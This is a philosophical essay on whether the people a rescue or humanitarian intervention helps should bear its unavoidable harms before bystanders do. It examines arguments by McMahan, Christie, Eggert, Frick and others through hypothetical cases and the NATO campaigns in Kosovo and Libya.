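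This reply compares the outcome with no rescue, which Bowen shows can be misleading. He imagines a river carrying a woman towards a waterfall. A passer-by can pull her out in a way that leaves her paralysed or in a way that breaks his own finger. She plainly has a complaint if he paralyses her to save his finger, even though she would rather be paralysed than left to die. Bowen argues that this is because the passer-by would have a duty to suffer a broken finger to spare someone paralysis.

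A beneficiary may therefore be entitled to a better rescue than the one she gets, even if hers is better than no rescue. The hostages are not entitled to a rescue that kills neutral civilians, because people don't normally have a duty to die for strangers, but they might be entitled to one that gives a few neutral civilians minor bruises. The comparison with no rescue is also open to challenge when, as here, the people in danger had a right not to be in danger.

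### The woman in the well again

Christie objects that McMahan treats two kinds of bad luck inconsistently. McMahan believes that an innocent threat keeps her full immunity. In a 2004 article he wrote that her part in causing the danger was a "wholly external fact" about her place in the chain of causes, with no more moral significance than a bystander's happening to be where killing her is the only way to save someone else. But people also become beneficiaries because of where they happen to be. The hostages didn't choose to be in a prison that a foreign army would attack. Christie asks how bad luck can weaken their immunity if it can't weaken an innocent threat's.

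He illustrates the problem with a version of the ray gun case in which a third party can save the man in the well only by seriously harming either him or the falling woman. The rescue benefits the man but not the woman, since he would have cushioned her landing. If she is morally on a par with a bystander, as McMahan thinks, the third party should harm the man. Christie notes that even philosophers who consider the man and the woman morally equal tend to admit that their view is counterintuitive. A view that favours the woman is presumably even harder to accept.

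McMahan could answer the charge of inconsistency by distinguishing between causing a danger and benefiting from its removal. The woman gets nothing in return for being harmed, so her part in causing the danger gives her no reason to accept the harm. The man, however, would be harmed while his life was being saved. It isn't unusual for benefit to matter where causation doesn't. If a storm damages a house, the owner normally pays for the repairs because he benefits from them, although he did no more than his neighbours to cause the storm.

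The awkward verdict about the well remains. But suppose the third party has to choose between harming the man and harming somebody standing safely at the top. The case is then like the broken arm with higher stakes, and harming the man no longer seems so strange. Christie's version is hard to accept largely because of the assumption that the falling woman is just like the person at the top. His example is at least as much of a problem for McMahan's view of innocent threats as for the beneficiary principle.

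Christie reports that two other defenders of the principle, Frowe and Øverland, disagree and think an innocent threat has an enforceable duty to let herself be harmed to prevent the danger she poses. The woman and the man would then both have weakened immunity, and Christie objects that this makes them closer to equal again unless they can be ranked. One natural ranking is that a person with a duty to bear a harm has less to complain about than a person who merely has good reason to accept it. On that ranking, the third party should harm the woman, as most people expect.

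### How much more harm should a beneficiary bear?

Because the harm in the broken-arm and hostage cases is the same size whoever suffers it, these cases can show that beneficiaries should bear the harm rather than bystanders when everything else is equal, but not how much extra harm they should bear to spare a bystander. Suppose Defender can save Victim's life either by a method that causes Victim ten units of harm or by one that causes a bystander one unit. If sparing bystanders has absolute priority, Victim must bear all ten units, as long as that is still better for him than no rescue.

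The alternative is to count harm to beneficiaries at a discount. Let *B* be the harm the beneficiary would suffer under one option, *S* the harm the bystander would suffer under the other, and *w* a weight between 0 and 1. The helper should put the harm on the beneficiary if

*w* × *B* < *S*

and on the bystander if *w* × *B* is greater than *S*. If *w* is 1, only the total matters. As *w* approaches 0, the rule approaches absolute priority. If *w* is one half, Victim's ten units count as five, which is still more than one, so Defender should harm the bystander. Victim would have to bear the harm only if *w* were below one tenth.

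When the harms are equal, every weight below 1 gives the same answer as absolute priority, so McMahan's verdicts in those cases do not commit him to absolute priority or to making Victim bear the ten units. He allows a helper to put harm on bystanders instead of beneficiaries, but only if this would "significantly decrease" the overall expected harm to innocent people. He says the same about the Greeks and Bulgarians, whom it might be permissible to sacrifice if far fewer innocent people would die as a result. Even soldiers defending their fellow citizens might be allowed to shift the harm to neutral civilians if that greatly reduced the number of deaths.

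Reducing the harm from ten units to one is surely a significant decrease. McMahan calls such a decrease a minimum condition, so it doesn't follow that Defender must, or even may, harm the bystander. But his view fits a weight below 1 much better than it fits absolute priority. The weight can't be very close to 1, because he would presumably not regard four deaths instead of five as a significant improvement.

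One way to estimate the weight *w* is to consider the case in which Victim defends himself. If Victim breaks Bystander's arm to spare his own, he harms one innocent person to protect another, himself, so he needs a lesser-evil justification. Suppose the harm he prevents must be at least *r* times as great as the harm he inflicts. The same requirement should apply to Defender when she acts for him, which makes *w* equal to 1/*r*. With the five-to-one ratio that McMahan infers from the trolley case, *w* would be 0.2. The soldiers could then kill one neutral civilian instead of five hostages, which exactly meets the ratio, but they could not kill two.

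The figure is no more reliable than the five-to-one ratio, which rests on weak evidence. The derivation also assumes that the harm involved in saving Victim is initially his, so that putting it on Bystander counts as shifting it. That seems right when Victim is defending himself, but someone who thinks innocent people should share unavoidable harm will deny it when a third party chooses. Still, the derivation helps explain the principle. The beneficiary bears more because the bystander has the ordinary protection against being harmed for someone else's rescue, and that protection is strong but not absolute.

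A single weight may be too simple, because small harms to bystanders might be easier to justify than the ratio for killing suggests. If a bystander would have a duty to accept a bruise to spare a stranger a broken arm, then a helper who bruises him imposes only a harm that he already had a duty to accept. McMahan sees some truth in the idea of spreading the costs when bystanders would have had a duty to contribute if they could.

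The answer also depends on how harms to different people are added up. Suppose a rescuer can save five people from death only by breaking an arm of each of them or by breaking one bystander's arm. If harms to the people helped count half as much as harms to bystanders, the five broken arms count as two and a half, so the bystander should suffer. But each of the five would gladly accept a broken arm to stay alive, and none of them would be worse off than without the rescue. If the rescuer considers people's complaints one at a time, only the bystander has one, so the five should each bear a broken arm. McMahan's appeals to the number of killings suggest that he would add the harms together. A philosopher who rejects adding harms this way could accept a much stronger form of the beneficiary principle.

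### When the helper could bear the harm herself

A helper can sometimes take the harm herself instead of harming the person she helps or a bystander. McMahan imagines a gang severely beating an innocent person while a police officer stands nearby. The officer can stop the attack in two ways. One poses no risk to him but injures the victim, though much less badly than the gang would. The other spares the victim but injures the officer, less badly than the first would injure the victim. McMahan thinks the officer should accept the injury. An ordinary passer-by, however, could choose the first way, and the victim could not fairly complain, because a passer-by has no professional duty to attempt a rescue.

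In Bowen's waterfall case, a passer-by rescues a drowning woman. If he can save her either by breaking her arm or by dislocating his own shoulder, Bowen thinks he may do either, because he would not ordinarily have a duty to dislocate his shoulder to spare someone a broken arm. But if he must either break his own finger or paralyse her, he has a duty to accept the broken finger. A helper without a professional role can therefore impose serious harm on the person being helped, but not when accepting a trivial harm would prevent it.

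The same difference arises between private rescuers and soldiers. McMahan imagines private individuals in Kosovo who could have saved a great many Albanians from Serbian forces, either by sacrificing some of their own lives or by using a method that killed an equal number of the Albanians. If they had no duty to intervene, he thinks it would have been permissible for them to protect themselves. The Albanians would have had reason to be grateful, and no right to complain that the rescuers should have died instead.

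Soldiers who intervene have less freedom because taking risks is part of their job, as it is for firefighters and lifeguards. The distinction between killing and letting die also limits them. A soldier who flies low to avoid hitting civilians may allow the enemy to kill him, but if he protects himself by bombing from a safe distance, he kills the civilians. McMahan thinks a soldier in this position may have to let himself die, even if the person he would otherwise kill is someone he came to save.

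The professional duty is easiest to explain for soldiers who volunteered in peacetime, since they consented to the risks. McMahan thinks conscripts can have it too if conscription is just and they had a duty to serve. He is unsure about people who enlist only because poverty leaves them almost no other way to earn a living. A person unjustly forced to fight in an optional humanitarian war may have no professional duty to take extra risks, but he would still be killing the civilians he bombed.

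In a war of national self-defence, the fact that civilians benefit from the fighting doesn't give their soldiers priority over them, because the soldiers benefit too. They would suffer the same occupation or persecution if nobody fought. Soldiers are also usually fitter and better armed than the civilians, who include their family, friends and fellow citizens. McMahan therefore thinks soldiers should take additional risks to avoid harming the people they defend.

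Other considerations favor limiting the risks soldiers must take. If states believed that their troops must always accept whatever risks would minimize civilian deaths, they might not intervene, and the people in danger would be worse off. McMahan takes this as a reason for the law to let soldiers pass some of the risk to beneficiaries, though he doesn't think it is the basic moral reason. In some wars, an army also has to preserve its soldiers to win, and losing them would mean more innocent deaths later. McMahan notes that this argument could justify killing civilians from the army's own country as readily as killing foreign ones.

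Bowen adds that the risk soldiers may pass on depends on whom they are helping. In his example, a whole persecuted population stands to benefit from an intervention. The 80 percent who welcome it live mostly in cities, and the 20 percent who refuse it live mostly in the mountains. Flying higher keeps the pilots safer from anti-aircraft fire but makes their bombs less accurate. Bowen thinks the pilots may fly higher over the cities than over the mountains, where they must fly as low as they would over a neutral country. Few air forces could find out so precisely who had consented, but the example shows how much they would have to do to follow his account of refusal.

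In Kosovo, NATO relied on bombing from altitudes beyond the range of Serbian anti-aircraft guns, and none of its forces died in the campaign. The bombs killed Albanian as well as Serbian civilians. McMahan argues that NATO's pilots could have identified and hit their targets more accurately by flying lower, and that ground troops would have helped even more. Since the Albanians were the expected beneficiaries, he thinks NATO was entitled to make them bear some of the harm, but not to spare its own forces all of it, because those forces had a professional duty to take risks and were doing the killing themselves.

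The absence of NATO deaths doesn't prove this on its own, because a very accurate air force might spare both its pilots and civilians. The case against NATO depends on how many civilians would have lived if its pilots had flown lower, and at what risk to the pilots. McMahan gives no figure for either, though he doesn't need an exact one to condemn a policy that gave the safety of NATO's forces almost absolute priority. Pattison (2014), in *Bombing the beneficiaries*, finds the same pattern in Libya in 2011, where NATO again relied largely on airpower and reported no casualties of its own. Its secretary-general said there were no confirmed civilian casualties either, but *The New York Times* investigated airstrike sites and found that NATO had killed at least 40 civilians there, and perhaps more than 70.

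## Does the answer change if the person helped may die, or is already a victim of wrongdoing?

The beneficiary principle is most convincing when the person harmed ends up better off overall, as Victim does when his arm breaks but he keeps his limb. A civilian who dies in a rescue gains nothing from it, and in most humanitarian interventions her own government was already wronging her. In *Compensating beneficiaries*, Linda Eggert argues that these two facts together defeat the principle in most of the wars to which its defenders apply it.

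### Two rescues at a cliff

Eggert compares two cases. In both, Perpetrator has pushed Victim off a cliff, meaning to kill him, and has run away. Victim is hanging from the edge, and Rescuer can reach him.

In Cliff 1, Rescuer can pull Victim up by one arm, which will break it. Or he can yank Victim up over the edge, which will leave Victim unhurt but knock Bystander down and break her arm. As in McMahan's case of the threatened limb, Eggert thinks Rescuer should break Victim's arm.

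In Cliff 2, the first method carries a 50 percent risk that Rescuer will lose hold of Victim, who will fall to his death. The second carries the same risk of knocking loose a rock that would fall on Bystander and kill her. Eggert sees no clear reason for Rescuer to prefer the first method. Both people are innocent, and if Victim falls, no benefit will offset his death.

### Harms that nobody can make good

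Eggert explains the difference with a distinction she takes from Rodin. A harm is compensable if a later payment or benefit can make up for it to the person who suffered it. On one test Rodin discusses, compensation is full if the victim would be indifferent between being harmed and then compensated, and never being harmed. A broken fence can pass this test, but death can't because the victim is no longer there to be compensated. Rodin also counts torture, rape and grievous bodily injury as non-compensable.

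The distinction matters to Rodin because it affects what happens to a right when someone justifiably infringes it. If a firefighter burns an acre of a farmer's land to stop a wildfire from engulfing five, the farmer's right is "transmuted into a right to compensation". If a rescuer kills the farmer, nothing replaces the farmer's right not to be killed. Rodin thinks this helps explain why burning one acre to save five can be justified when intentionally killing one person to save five cannot.

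The possibility of redress also affects how he treats risk. Someone who creates a 50 percent chance of doing $1,000 of damage is liable to only $500 of defensive harm, since the property's owner can wait and claim redress. But a person forced to play Russian roulette could not claim redress if he died, so he may kill whoever is forcing him, even if only one of the gun's ten chambers is loaded.

Defenders of the beneficiary principle often treat the rescue as compensation for the harm it causes. In Cliff 1 this makes sense, because Victim's life is worth much more to him than an unbroken arm. In Cliff 2 he gets no compensation if the rescue fails. Eggert concludes that harming the beneficiary is clearly the lesser evil only if he will still be better off after the harm.

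Rodin's account gives her only limited support. He treats the impossibility of compensation as an extra reason against killing anyone, and Bystander's death would be as impossible to compensate as Victim's, so this reason counts equally against both methods in Cliff 2. Rodin also evidently thinks that who benefits can help to justify even a risk of death. In defending a road planner who foresees that some drivers will die in collisions, he points out that the people at risk are the people who will use the road. He cites other facts too, including that drivers choose to take the risk, which Victim did not.

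The boundary between the two kinds of harm is also less sharp than the cliff cases suggest. Karhu, in *Non-Compensable Harms*, calls a harm non-compensable if its victim can't be compensated in full, which includes many harms that money can partly repair. For example, a state can partly but not fully compensate a man who has spent most of his life in prison for a crime he did not commit. Karhu allows that even a killing might be partly compensable, if satisfying the wishes that dead people had about the future can benefit them.

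Whether a harm is compensable is a different question from whether the rescue outweighs it. Suppose Rescuer can save Victim's life only by a method that leaves Victim unable to walk. No payment could fully make up for that, but Victim may still be much better off than if he had died. Suppose instead that Villain is about to break Victim's finger, and the only way to stop him has an even chance of breaking two of Victim's fingers. Broken fingers are compensable, but if two break, Victim will be worse off than if nobody had helped. Eggert's argument depends on whether the beneficiary ends up better off, so by that argument the principle should cover some terrible injuries and exclude some minor ones.

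### What a chance of survival is worth

One reply to Eggert is that Victim does gain something in Cliff 2, because the first method raises his chance of survival from zero to 50 percent and leaves Bystander safe. The second method, if it is sure to save Victim, lowers Bystander's chance from 100 percent to 50. Similarly, a patient who will otherwise die may sensibly agree to an operation that kills half the people who have it. She gains a chance of living, even though nobody could compensate her if she died.

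Eggert says that people who suffer a harm of this kind will be worse off overall. That may be true of some of the hundred hostages, who might have survived if the soldiers had stayed away, but Victim is no worse off if Rescuer drops him than if Rescuer had walked past. Eggert could still insist that a chance of a benefit is not a benefit, and that Victim gets no benefit if he falls. Whether that matters depends on how far good prospects can justify a bad outcome, which is a general question about risk.

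Cliff 2 is also an awkward test of the beneficiary principle. Losing hold of a man who is already falling looks more like failing to save him than like killing him, whereas dislodging a rock onto Bystander is killing her. The presumption against shifting harm would therefore protect Bystander even if it made no difference who benefited. The second method may also exceed the limit on harming bystanders. It saves one life at an even chance of taking another, a ratio of two to one. Rodin notes that the assumption in standard versions of the trolley problem is that five lives must be saved to justify killing one. If so, the second method may be disproportionate, and Rescuer could then not use it whoever benefits.

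In a cleaner case, Rescuer would be the killer either way and the risk would be small. Suppose Perpetrator is about to shoot Victim, and Rescuer can stop him by firing from either of two angles. From one angle, the bullet has a 5 percent chance of also killing Victim; from the other, it has the same chance of killing Bystander. Death still can't be compensated, so Eggert's first argument still gives Rescuer no reason to prefer either angle. But it seems fairly clear that he should choose the one that endangers Victim, whose chance of survival will rise from zero to 95 percent. The intuition persists when the harm is death, though it may be weaker than when the harm is a broken arm.

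### The wrong comparison

Eggert's second argument would apply even if a chance of survival counts as a benefit. People benefit from something only in comparison with an alternative. Victim benefits from being rescued in comparison with being killed by Perpetrator, but Eggert thinks this is the wrong comparison because Victim had a right not to be killed. In her view, being spared a wrong is not a benefit that can weaken a person's protection against further harm. If it were, the wrong already done to Victim would become a reason to endanger him again.

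The argument has some force. Just before the push, Rescuer had no more reason to risk Victim's life than Bystander's. If the beneficiary principle is correct, Perpetrator, by trying to murder Victim, gave Rescuer a reason to risk Victim's life rather than Bystander's. In *Compensating beneficiaries*, Eggert makes the related argument that what a victim is owed sometimes depends on what other people ought to have done rather than on what would actually have happened.

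But Victim's right not to be pushed was a right against Perpetrator. Suppose Perpetrator repented and hauled Victim up himself, breaking Victim's arm. It would be outrageous for him to defend himself by pointing out that Victim was better off than if he had fallen. Bystander, however, did nothing to put Victim in danger, and is asking only why she should bear the risk of getting him out. Victim's complaint against Perpetrator does not give him a claim on Bystander, just as a man whose bicycle has been stolen isn't entitled to his neighbour's.

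The argument is also a problem for Eggert's verdict in Cliff 1, where Perpetrator pushed Victim too. If being spared a wrong is not a relevant benefit, it can't outweigh the broken arm, and Rescuer has no reason to break Victim's arm instead of Bystander's. Eggert replies that the origin of the danger doesn't matter when the benefit outweighs the harm. But the benefit outweighs the harm only when compared with Victim's being murdered, and she rejects that comparison in Cliff 2.

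Eggert might do better to say that the benefit should be discounted, a word she sometimes uses, rather than ignored. Even a small fraction of the value of a life outweighs a broken arm, so a discount would explain Cliff 1. It would not explain Cliff 2, because if everything else there is equal, as she intends, any benefit that remains after the discount is a reason for Victim to bear the risk.

### Pushed or tripped

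Eggert applies her second argument only to victims of wrongdoing. If Victim had tripped and gone over the edge, she thinks Rescuer would be allowed to use the method that risks Victim's life, even though nothing could compensate him for his death. So on her view, a non-compensable harm defeats the beneficiary principle only if the danger also results from wrongdoing. Her verdicts on the four possible cases are as follows.

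| | Rescue will break an arm | Rescue carries a 50% risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator pushed Victim | Victim should bear the harm | Victim and Bystander have equally strong claims |
| Victim tripped | Victim should bear the harm | Victim may be made to bear the risk |

McMahan's principle would favour harming Victim in all four cases, because it depends only on whether the rescue reduces Victim's overall risk. McMahan and Eggert therefore disagree about only one case, the potentially lethal rescue of someone who has been wronged, but it is the one that most resembles a humanitarian intervention.

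Eggert gives several reasons for treating the push and the fall differently. She thinks the duty to help victims of injustice may be stronger than the duty to help victims of misfortune, other things equal. Being wronged may also be bad in a way that bad luck is not, and rights violations create duties of repair that accidents don't.

Duus-Otterström and Page (2023) independently support the first of these claims. In *Defeating Wrongdoing*, they examine four arguments for giving victims of unjust harm priority over victims of bad luck. They reject the arguments that such victims suffer more, that helping them first would prevent future injustice, and that it would be good for the perpetrators. They accept the fourth argument, that giving these victims priority is impersonally better, meaning better in a way that doesn't depend on its being better for anyone in particular. So if one person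 had been pushed off the cliff and another had tripped, and Rescuer could reach only one, he would have a reason to save the one who was pushed.

That is a choice between two people who both need help, whereas Bystander is safe unless Rescuer endangers her. A reason to help Victim before other people in danger is not yet a reason to put a safe person at risk for him. Eggert says only that Victim's claim is no weaker than Bystander's. But if Rescuer tosses a coin in Cliff 2, as Eggert suggests he might, Bystander has a 25 percent chance of being killed. If Victim had tripped instead of being pushed, Rescuer could have spared Bystander any risk. It is hard to see how he could justify that difference to her, since she had nothing to do with the push.

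The origin of a danger can clearly matter when one of the people at risk is responsible for it. In an example from *Reciprocity, Inequality and Unsuccessful Rescues*, Anne and Beth are stuck on separate trolley tracks because of a natural misfortune, and Claire, who can save only one, should give them equal chances. The paper contrasts this with a case in which Beth has tied Anne to the track to kill her. Similarly, Rescuer would have an excellent reason to use the second method if Perpetrator were the person standing under the rock.

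### Having suffered enough

Wrongdoing might matter for the simpler reason that persecuted people have often suffered terribly before anyone comes to help. McMahan accepts that equality may therefore favour spreading some of the risk to people who have been luckier, but only if this significantly reduces the total expected harm. So a beaten man who must break an arm to save his limb may not choose Bystander's arm on the ground that he has already suffered enough.

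This is a good answer to the idea that past suffering exempts people from further costs. Villain had already wronged the man, but that gave the man no right to break Bystander's arm. It doesn't refute Eggert, however, who can agree with McMahan here because the man would be better off with a broken arm than without his limb.

A test of her view has to use a case where the harm is death. Suppose Victim has been pushed off the cliff and can climb back by either of two routes. One carries a 5 percent risk that he will fall, and the other a 5 percent risk that he will dislodge a rock and kill Bystander. We might forgive him for taking the second route, but he could hardly claim that being pushed gives him a right to take it. If a helper may do no more to bystanders than the person she is helping may do, then Rescuer may not choose that route for him either.

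Eggert could reply that Victim is favouring himself, whereas a rescuer who tosses a coin favours nobody. But a coin toss is fair only if Victim and Bystander have equal claims to avoid a risk that exists because Victim needs saving. Someone who believes that innocent people should share unavoidable harm will say that the claims are equal, and on that view a man who tripped has the same claim as a man who was pushed.

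## Is it enough that everyone at risk had better prospects beforehand?

A rescue can improve the prospects of everyone it is meant to help and still kill some of them. Suppose a militia is about to kill 200 of the 1,000 people in a valley, and nobody knows which 200. An outside force can defeat the militia, but the militia will kill 20 people first and the force's bombs will kill another 20. Each inhabitant's risk of death falls from 20 percent to 4 percent, so they all have reason to want the force to come. But about 16 of the 20 people who die in the bombing would have survived if the force had stayed away.

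The claim that the rescue was fair even to those 16, because it improved their prospects beforehand, is an ex ante justification. Such a justification is based on people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, whereas an ex post justification is based on what actually happens to each person. Defenders of the beneficiary principle need an ex ante justification in cases like this one because these 16 people end up worse off.

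### A million children and two vaccines

Johann Frick defends ex ante justification within contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right only if the agent could justify it to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally. Many small complaints therefore can't add up to outweigh one large one.

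In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and we can produce only one of two vaccines. The first would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The second would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so about 1,000 would die. Contractualists who judge by outcomes seem forced to choose the first vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

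Frick thinks they should choose the second vaccine, and he argues from the case of a single child. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, values full health at 10 for her, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The first vaccine then gives her an expected value of 8 and the second 9.99, so anyone choosing purely for her sake would choose the second. The same is true of each of the million children, so whoever decides can tell every child that the choice was in her own best interest. The force could say the same to everyone in the valley.

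Scanlon originally rejected this way of thinking because a rule can be in everyone's interest when people adopt it but later require something terrible. Suikkanen's example of such an "ex ante rule" picks a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments, whether they agree or not. Everyone might expect to gain from the medical advances. Frick answers with a "decomposition test", which requires the agent to be able to justify what he does at each stage of a rule to each person at that time. Experimenting on an unwilling person fails this test, however good her prospects were when people adopted the rule.

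The test distinguishes between rescues that look the same at the outset. Suppose the force's bombs are so inaccurate that nobody can tell, even as the planes take off, whom they will hit. Each inhabitant faces a 2 percent risk from the raid and escapes a much larger one, so the pilots can justify the raid to her as they carry it out. Now suppose that all 20 deaths will come from an attack on one ammunition store, and that by the day of the attack the pilots know which 20 people are sheltering beside it. The attack means certain death for those 20, while nobody else faces more than a 20 percent risk if the store survives. The pilots can't justify the attack to the 20 by telling them that, when the force made its plans, each had only a one-in-fifty chance of being there. The attack may still be a lesser evil, since it kills 20 people to prevent 180 killings, but that justification would apply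 even if the 20 were bystanders.

Rüger doubts that it can matter so much whether anyone knows who the victims are. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and lets someone choose whether he shoots at one box or at the other 25. The one box is made of ordinary glass, so the hostage inside would die. The other 25 are made of heavier glass, which would stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the hostages, leaving each with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist will save her, because death is so much worse than disfigurement. If the boxes are opaque, however, nobody knows who would die, and each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.6 if the villain fires the single shot and 9.5 if he fires the 25. An ex ante contractualist must then let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

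Given his objection, a commander might have a motive not to find out who is sheltering beside the ammunition store. Frick has a partial answer, because he allows people to act in ignorance only when finding out would demand more of them than is reasonable. The commander must not ignore a reconnaissance photograph, but he need not delay the rescue for weeks to take a census. This answer doesn't help with the opaque boxes, since nobody can look inside them. But if Rüger's figures are right, every hostage there has reason to want the single shot, and it seems odd to refuse it for their sake.

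Suikkanen proposes a compromise in which people can object both to the harm they suffered and to the risks they faced. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still complain about the risk. This view favours the rescue in the valley. Without the rescue, the militia's victims could object to their deaths and to a 20 percent risk, while those who die in the rescue can object to their deaths and to a risk of only 4 percent. The view also leaves those killed by the rescue force with a complaint, which seems right because they still lost their lives, even if their better prospects beforehand may explain why the force came.

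### Why this group and not another?

Eggert argues that the beneficiary principle works much better for one person than for a group, a difficulty she calls the problem of collective risk. When a rescuer breaks Victim's arm to save his life, the person harmed also benefits, but when a force kills some members of a population to save the rest, the people killed don't. McMahan has described the Albanians in Kosovo as beneficiaries "as a group", but Eggert points out that he can't rely on this, because he strongly rejects the idea that belonging to a group can make someone liable to attack.

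The ex ante reply is that the principle doesn't need to treat the group as one person, because the rescue lowers each valley inhabitant's own risk. This is a good reply wherever the rescue does lower everyone's risk. But suppose 30 people live beside the ammunition store and can't leave, so the rescue raises their risk from 20 percent to 50 percent. The rescue was never expected to benefit them, even if it lowers the average risk in the valley.

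Eggert also objects that ex ante reasoning shows how to share a risk fairly within a group, but not why that group should carry it. Suppose someone must either harm one particular person for certain or expose ten people, including her, to a one-in-ten risk of the same harm. Sharing the risk seems fairer, because the ten are equally innocent. But the fairness of sharing it among them gives no reason to think that any of them has weaker protection than an eleventh person outside the group.

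A defender of the principle could reply that the eleventh person doesn't need rescuing, so a risk to her is not part of a good bet for her. That explains why the force can give the valley's inhabitants a justification that it can't give to outsiders. But it doesn't show that the inhabitants should bear the risk, because contractualists also have to compare the complaints against each available policy. Suppose the force could avoid killing the 20 inhabitants by taking a route on which its bombs would kill 20 people in a neighbouring town of 50,000 that is otherwise in no danger. Endangering the valley adds two percentage points to each inhabitant's risk, while endangering the town gives each resident a risk of one in 2,500. If the strength of a complaint depends only on the size of the risk, the inhabitants have the stronger complaint, so the force should endanger the town instead.

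So the theory that was supposed to support the beneficiary principle can favour harming bystanders if there are enough of them. To avoid this result, its defenders have to say that the townspeople have an especially strong objection to risks that others impose on them for someone else's sake. That is plausible, but the objection comes from the ordinary presumption against harming one person to help another, and good prospects alone can't justify it.

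Eggert adds that an army has to consider outcomes as well as prospects. To decide whether an attack is proportionate, the army must consider how many innocent people it expects to kill, whoever they turn out to be. It is not obvious how a contractualist who considers only individual complaints could take that number into account.

### By whose estimate?

Christie asks whose expectation makes a person an expected beneficiary. It can't be the person's own, since she may be unconscious, or may reasonably but wrongly believe that the rescue will help her. A rescuer who knew of her mistake could hardly use it to justify endangering her.

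Relying on the rescuer's estimate is no better. Suppose soldiers reasonably but wrongly believe that the militia plans to kill a certain woman, and they put her in grave danger while attacking the militia. On this view, their mistake would weaken her protection, and Christie objects that she would then have no right to defend herself against them. A person's moral status presumably depends on facts about her, not on what other people believe.

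McMahan avoids both problems by using objective probabilities, the chances that exist whatever anyone believes. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* similarly argues that contractualists should discount complaints by objective risk. Frick instead uses probabilities based on the available evidence, and Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at all. If everything is determined in advance, the people the bombs will kill never had a chance of surviving the rescue, so objectively they were never expected beneficiaries.

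Even if objective chances exist, rescuers can only estimate them, and they will sometimes make reasonable mistakes. In Christie's original case, Defender must endanger either Brown, whom Jones may kill next, or Black, who seems safe. But Jones might secretly be planning to kill Black too, which would make Black a beneficiary who only looks like a bystander. Christie gives a historical example. If the Allies had fought Germany over the Sudetenland in 1938, Jews elsewhere in Europe might have seemed neutral bystanders, although they would have benefited enormously from a German defeat. A real bystander could then complain that she was bearing a risk that the principle assigned to somebody else.

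Mistaking a bystander for a beneficiary is worse. On McMahan's account of self-defence, someone who innocently mistakes a harmless person for an attacker and uses force against him becomes liable to defensive harm. If the same applies here, a rescuer could lose his own protection through a blameless error about who would benefit. Christie thinks this is too harsh on people trying to do their duty or more.

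He admits that any theory of defence based on objective probabilities faces a version of this problem. The mistake also seems less serious than shooting a harmless person. If the harm is within the limit on harming bystanders, the rescuer would have been allowed to inflict it on the same woman had there been no alternative, so his error is only about which innocent person should suffer it. A reasonable response is to judge the rescuer by the evidence he had or should have gathered, and to decide what he owes the woman by the facts. The principle could then still guide his choice, but it would be harder to treat it as a claim about how much protection each person really has.

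### When does someone count as a beneficiary?

Defender's shot lowers Brown's risk, so he benefits from that particular act. Many acts of war do not benefit the bystanders they endanger. The people sheltering beside the ammunition store, for example, gain nothing from the bomb that kills them, although they had reason to want the campaign that includes it.

McMahan defends the principle by appealing to how strategies work. When a government is deciding whether to fight in defence of a population, everyone in that population may have reason to want the war, even though they know it will later require acts that make some of them expected victims. If soldiers could perform only acts that benefited everyone they endangered, they couldn't carry out the strategy, and the whole population would lose the protection it wanted. In a passage Christie quotes, McMahan therefore says that what matters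 about a strategy is whether people are "expected beneficiaries when it is adopted, rather than later during its implementation".

Christie replies that people's prospects change. Suppose minority group A expects to benefit when a war begins and group B seems uninvolved. Some years later, continuing the war will help B but not A. It would be strange to go on treating A's members as beneficiaries for reasons that no longer apply, especially if they never consented. But if the soldiers keep updating their view of who benefits, Christie sees no natural place to stop until they are assessing each act separately. McMahan himself thinks the principle would then be impossible to apply to war.

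There may be a place to stop, because the two kinds of change differ. If A no longer benefits from the war, whoever directs it must decide again whether to continue, and should reconsider who stands to gain. But the plan always involved somebody being in the position of the people beside the ammunition store, so finding themselves there doesn't show them that the plan was a bad one. McMahan could therefore say that people's status should change whenever the plan comes up for decision, but not every time a pilot carries out part of it.

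This would deal with groups A and B, but it wouldn't satisfy the people beside the store. They can accept that the plan once improved their prospects and still ask why a plan they never agreed to should count against them now. Frick's test supports their complaint, since it requires a justification at the time of the attack. McMahan has explained why they had reason to want the strategy, but he needs a further argument to show that their protection is now weaker than a bystander's.

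### Pooling every risk

Christie's strongest argument begins by supposing that McMahan can answer them. The soldiers can tell an expected victim that the strategy was in her interest before anyone knew where the bombs would fall. But they can give a bystander a similar answer. Before anyone knew who would need rescuing, she too had reason to accept a general strategy under which rescuers always cause the least total harm, because everyone might need rescuing one day and so gains from a policy that kills fewer innocent people. If people should pool their risks, Christie sees no reason for them to do so separately for each war.

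Suppose each rescue will kill either ten of the people it helps or eight outsiders. Upland and Lowland have equal populations. There will be ten rescues, and in each one the outsiders at risk live in the country that is not being helped. The table compares a rule that always makes the people helped bear the harm with a rule that minimizes total deaths.

| | The people helped bear the harm | Rescuers minimize total deaths |
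|---|---|---|
| Five rescues in each country | 50 die in each country | 40 die in each country |
| Nine rescues in Upland, one in Lowland | 90 Uplanders and 10 Lowlanders die | 8 Uplanders and 72 Lowlanders die |

When the two countries need rescuing equally often, everyone's prospects are better if rescuers minimize deaths. Bystanders are then no longer exempt from harm when sparing them would lead to more deaths. But if a rescue would kill the same number either way, pooling gives nobody a reason to prefer one rule to the other. The argument therefore counts against the extra weight that McMahan gives to harming bystanders, but not against a principle that only breaks ties.

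When the risks are unequal, the argument fails on its own terms. Minimizing deaths still saves 20 lives overall, but it multiplies the Lowlanders' losses by seven, so they have good reason to reject it. In general, let *p* be the share of rescues that take place in a person's own country, *b* the number of people helped who would die in each rescue, and *s* the number of outsiders who would die instead. The minimizing rule improves her prospects only if

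(1 − *p*) × *s* < *p* × *b*

With ten deaths against eight, *p* must be more than about 44 percent. Christie is right that all of us are at some risk of needing rescue, but the risk is much lower in stable countries than under murderous governments.

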